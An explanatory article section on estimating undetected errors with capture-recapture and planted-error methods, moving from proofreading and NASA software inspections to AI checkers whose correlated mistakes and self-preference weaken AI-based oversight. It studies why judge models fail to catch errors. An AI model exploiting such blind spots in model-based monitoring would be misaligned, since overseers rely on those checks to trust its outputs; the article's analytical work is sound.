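Each reader found 33 of the other's 42 errors, which suggests that each catches 79% of all errors. This puts the estimated total at about 53, with two or three errors missed by both readers. In fact, both readers missed the same 49 errors, and each caught only 42% of the total. Their lists overlap so much because both contain nearly all the obvious errors.

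Separate estimates for obvious and subtle errors would be right on average if someone could sort the errors correctly. But more than half the time, the two readers would catch no subtle error in common, so the formula would divide by zero.

If *d* is the chance that a reader finds a given error, and it is the same for both readers, then:

estimated total ≈ true total × (average *d*)² / average of *d*²

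The average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so differences in visibility lower the estimate. They can also distort a comparison between two models. Suppose a new model makes only 4 of the obvious errors but all 60 subtle ones. The true number of errors falls by 36%, from 100 to 64, while the estimate falls by 55%, from 53 to 24. If the next model makes none of the obvious errors but still makes the 60 subtle ones, all its errors are equally hard to see and the estimate becomes accurate. It would rise from 24 to about 60, even though the model had improved.

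In *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, Tierney (1983) found the same problem in a method for deciding how many times to proofread a text, which assumed that every misprint was equally easy to catch. Tierney objected that most readers notice "adn" more easily than a misspelled German journal title or a wrong reference to an equation. If readers have a 90% chance of catching each misprint every time they read the text, one in 10,000 should survive four readings. In Tierney's worst case, where the chance varied between misprints but averaged 90%, 22 in 10,000 survived.

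When readers look for different things, the estimate is too high instead of too low. Suppose a text contains 50 wrong dates and 50 wrong sums. A historian catches 90% of the dates and 10% of the sums, and an accountant does the reverse. Each finds 50 errors, but they have only 9 in common, so the estimated total is 278, although the text contains 100 errors and the pair found 91 of them. A company that assigned its auditors different specialities would greatly overestimate its errors in the same way.

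### Software inspections

Software engineers adopted capture-recapture to decide when to stop inspecting a document. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces its first use in inspections to Stephen Eick and colleagues in the early 1990s. Eick's team didn't know how many defects the documents contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but this is a weak test because they couldn't know what they had all missed.

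Software professionals at NASA had inspected eight documents describing what a program should do, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Briand and colleagues grouped the inspectors' results into many different teams and compared each team's estimate with the known number of defects.

Most estimates were too low. With two inspectors, an estimator of Polya's type was typically 45% too low. Briand and colleagues considered every estimator too inaccurate for teams of fewer than four. With four or five inspectors, the best estimators allowed for some defects being harder to find than others. Allowing for differences in the inspectors' skill added little, perhaps because all of them were experienced.

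They recommended the **jackknife** estimator, which uses the number of errors that only one person found. If many errors are on only one list, there are probably many more on none. In its simplest form, with *k* checkers:

total ≈ errors found + (*k* − 1) / *k* × errors that only one checker found

Four readers of the text with 40 obvious and 60 subtle errors would find about 61 errors, 18 of them found by only one reader. The jackknife estimate would be 74, which is better than 53 but still well short of the true total of 100. Other estimators came closer on average in the NASA data but were sometimes far off, and one estimate was about 15 times the true number.

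Briand and colleagues also tried multiplying each estimate by a correction factor derived from the other documents. For teams of two or three, the worst underestimates were still too low, and estimates that had been roughly right became too high.

The reference count included only defects that people had found at some stage, so the estimates may have been even further below the true number. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used defects that students had made naturally while writing requirements for a real program. Its estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second, but they still helped to decide whether another inspection was worthwhile.

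### Identical finds, different totals

Even with more checkers, it may be impossible to tell from their results how many errors are left. Link (2004) proved this in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* with examples about trapping animals, and the same mathematics applies to checkers and errors. The table restates one example as five checkers who together find 100 errors, under two assumptions about how the errors' visibility varies.

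| | First assumption | Second assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One checker found it | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| Two checkers found it | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| Three checkers found it | 16.5 | 16.6 |
| Four checkers found it | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| All five found it | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Nobody found it | 83 | 156 |

Nobody could tell the two cases apart without an enormous sample, yet one has almost twice as many missed errors as the other. In another of Link's examples, the finds are the same on average but the estimates of what remains are 15 and 22, so even unlimited data could not tell them apart. Every animal in that example has at least a 5% chance of capture, so the problem is not simply that some animals are impossible to catch. Link (2003), *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, had earlier reached the same conclusion about reasonable models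 in general.

Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, thought Link had gone too far in saying that, without strong assumptions, the finds reveal essentially nothing about what remains. The data can't set an upper limit, but they can set a lower one. One such limit is:

missed ≥ (*k* − 1) / (2*k*) × (errors that one checker found)² / (errors that two checkers found)

For the five checkers, this gives at least 25 missed errors, which is consistent with both 83 and 156. A company can therefore use overlapping checks to show that its chatbot makes too many errors, but not that it makes few. Even the lower limit assumes that the checkers find errors of the same difficulty independently, so it can be too high if they specialise in different kinds of error.

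### Planting known errors

Planting errors measures a detection rate directly. Briand and colleagues credit the idea in software to Harlan Mills, who proposed in 1972 that developers add known defects to a program before testing it, a method called **error seeding**. The estimate is:

real errors ≈ real errors found × planted errors / planted errors found

For example, a company plants 50 errors among a chatbot's answers, and its checkers find 40 of them along with 60 real errors. The checkers caught 80% of the planted errors, so the 60 real errors they found should be 80% of all the real ones. That implies 75 real errors in total, 15 of which the checkers missed.

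Planted errors give a good estimate only if they are as hard to notice as the real ones. If checkers catch 80% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, the 60 real errors they found came from a total of 150, and 90 remain. According to Briand and colleagues, John Musa and colleagues objected that seeded software defects are much easier to find than natural ones. For example, the Suez Canal opened in 1869, and a checker who notices a planted date of 1969 could still miss a real error that gives the date as 1867.

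Airports use planted images to test baggage screeners. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener reacts, and then reveals that it was a test. The test images make targets less rare, which may help screeners stay alert. The measured detection rate may therefore overstate how well screeners do at checkpoints that don't use them. Tests that use pictures of known weapons also can't measure how well screeners would recognise a new kind of bomb.

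Errors planted in text can be easier to catch than real ones because they can contradict the rest of the document. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific manuscripts. In one example, the researchers changed a "2.25× speed-up" to "2.5×" in one place but left the correct figure in the results. A careful reader could catch the contradiction without knowing the subject. If the original scientists had measured the speed-up wrongly, the same wrong figure would probably appear throughout the paper.

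Natural errors avoid this problem but take a lot of work to collect. For *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts spent 90 hours checking 900 answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2. The best AI checkers of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, caught only a small share of the errors and did much worse than people. Those models are now old, and the collection leaves out any errors that the experts missed.

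Planting errors can quickly reveal that a checker is poor. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers asked a model to check a table of information from published documents. They had entered ten wrong publication dates, and the model approved nine. It also missed that they had swapped two columns and two rows, and it cited page numbers to support the misplaced entries.

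The model caught one of the ten planted date errors, which suggests a detection rate of 10%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 45%. If the model then found three real date errors, the true number could be from 7 to about 1,200. Ten planted errors were enough to show that the model was unreliable at checking dates, but far too few to estimate how many real errors it would miss.

### AI checkers that make the same mistakes

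Both methods are quick with AI models, because two of them can check thousands of answers in minutes. But if both models have learned the same falsehood, neither will flag an answer that repeats it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

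Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone. More importantly, accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than inaccurate models did, even when the models came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they approved wrong answers they would have given too. They underrated more accurate models, because they rejected correct answers to questions the judges themselves had got wrong. If a company keeps the same judge while its chatbot goes from less accurate than the judge to more accurate, the judge's ratings will understate the improvement.

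Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so the researchers used a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band.

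They found that judges also favour models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5 72B rated its smaller relative, Qwen2.5 7B, as 71% correct and Llama 3.1 70B as 67% correct. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%.

Wrong reference answers, which distort scores more as models improve, may explain part of the trend. When a benchmark's reference answer is wrong, good models tend to agree on the right one, and the benchmark counts their agreement as a shared error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that three AI judges repeated another model's confident errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One explanation it considers is similar: the models may all have followed the written scoring criteria, while the human label departed from them.

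Newer models still share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. They measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, they provide roughly as much information as this many independent judges:

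effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Suppose two checkers each caught 920 of 1,000 errors, and missed the same error 7.7 times as often as independent checkers would. About 49 errors would get past both checkers, but the capture-recapture estimate would be one.

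Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause. Adjusting for how hard the pairs were for the small models made almost no difference. High accuracy is not the whole explanation, because on a second test, about the safety of responses, the same three models were only 71% accurate and their errors were still strongly correlated (0.60). Systematic bias in the human labels could also have distorted the result.

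Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones would. Asking one model repeatedly has a similar limit because it may give the same wrong answer each time.

A weaker model can be a more useful second checker than a strong one. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the leading models' errors correlated at only 0.07 with the small models' errors, and adding the small models doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, a majority vote of all eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. The small models added information about where errors might be, but they also made more mistakes.

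A company could therefore have experts check the answers on which models disagree, instead of settling the disagreements by a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Experts who checked every question on which the models disagreed would miss a wrong answer only if all 15 models had given it. They would still need to check a random sample of the unanimous answers to estimate how often that happens.

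### Checkers that flag too little

AI checkers can also share a tendency to approve faulty text. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models on whether sentences in 30 languages contained an error. Professional linguists supplied 100 sentences per language, half of them with an error. One Finnish example used "Thaimaaseen" for "to Thailand" instead of the correct "Thaimaahan".

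The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A model that caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 12% of the correct sentences would get that score. The models mostly erred by accepting faulty sentences rather than rejecting correct ones. Burkert and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat an error as normal if it is common in their training text. Models from different companies train on much of the same text, so they may well accept the same errors.

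These scores don't show how well models check ordinary writing. The linguists kept only sentences that at least two of five test models got wrong, and the researchers then selected the hardest. If a company used these sentences as planted errors, it would probably overestimate how many real errors its checkers miss. Suppose a checker catches 44% of the test errors but 80% of ordinary ones. If it finds 80 of 100 ordinary errors, the seeding formula gives a total of about 182 (80 ÷ 0.44).
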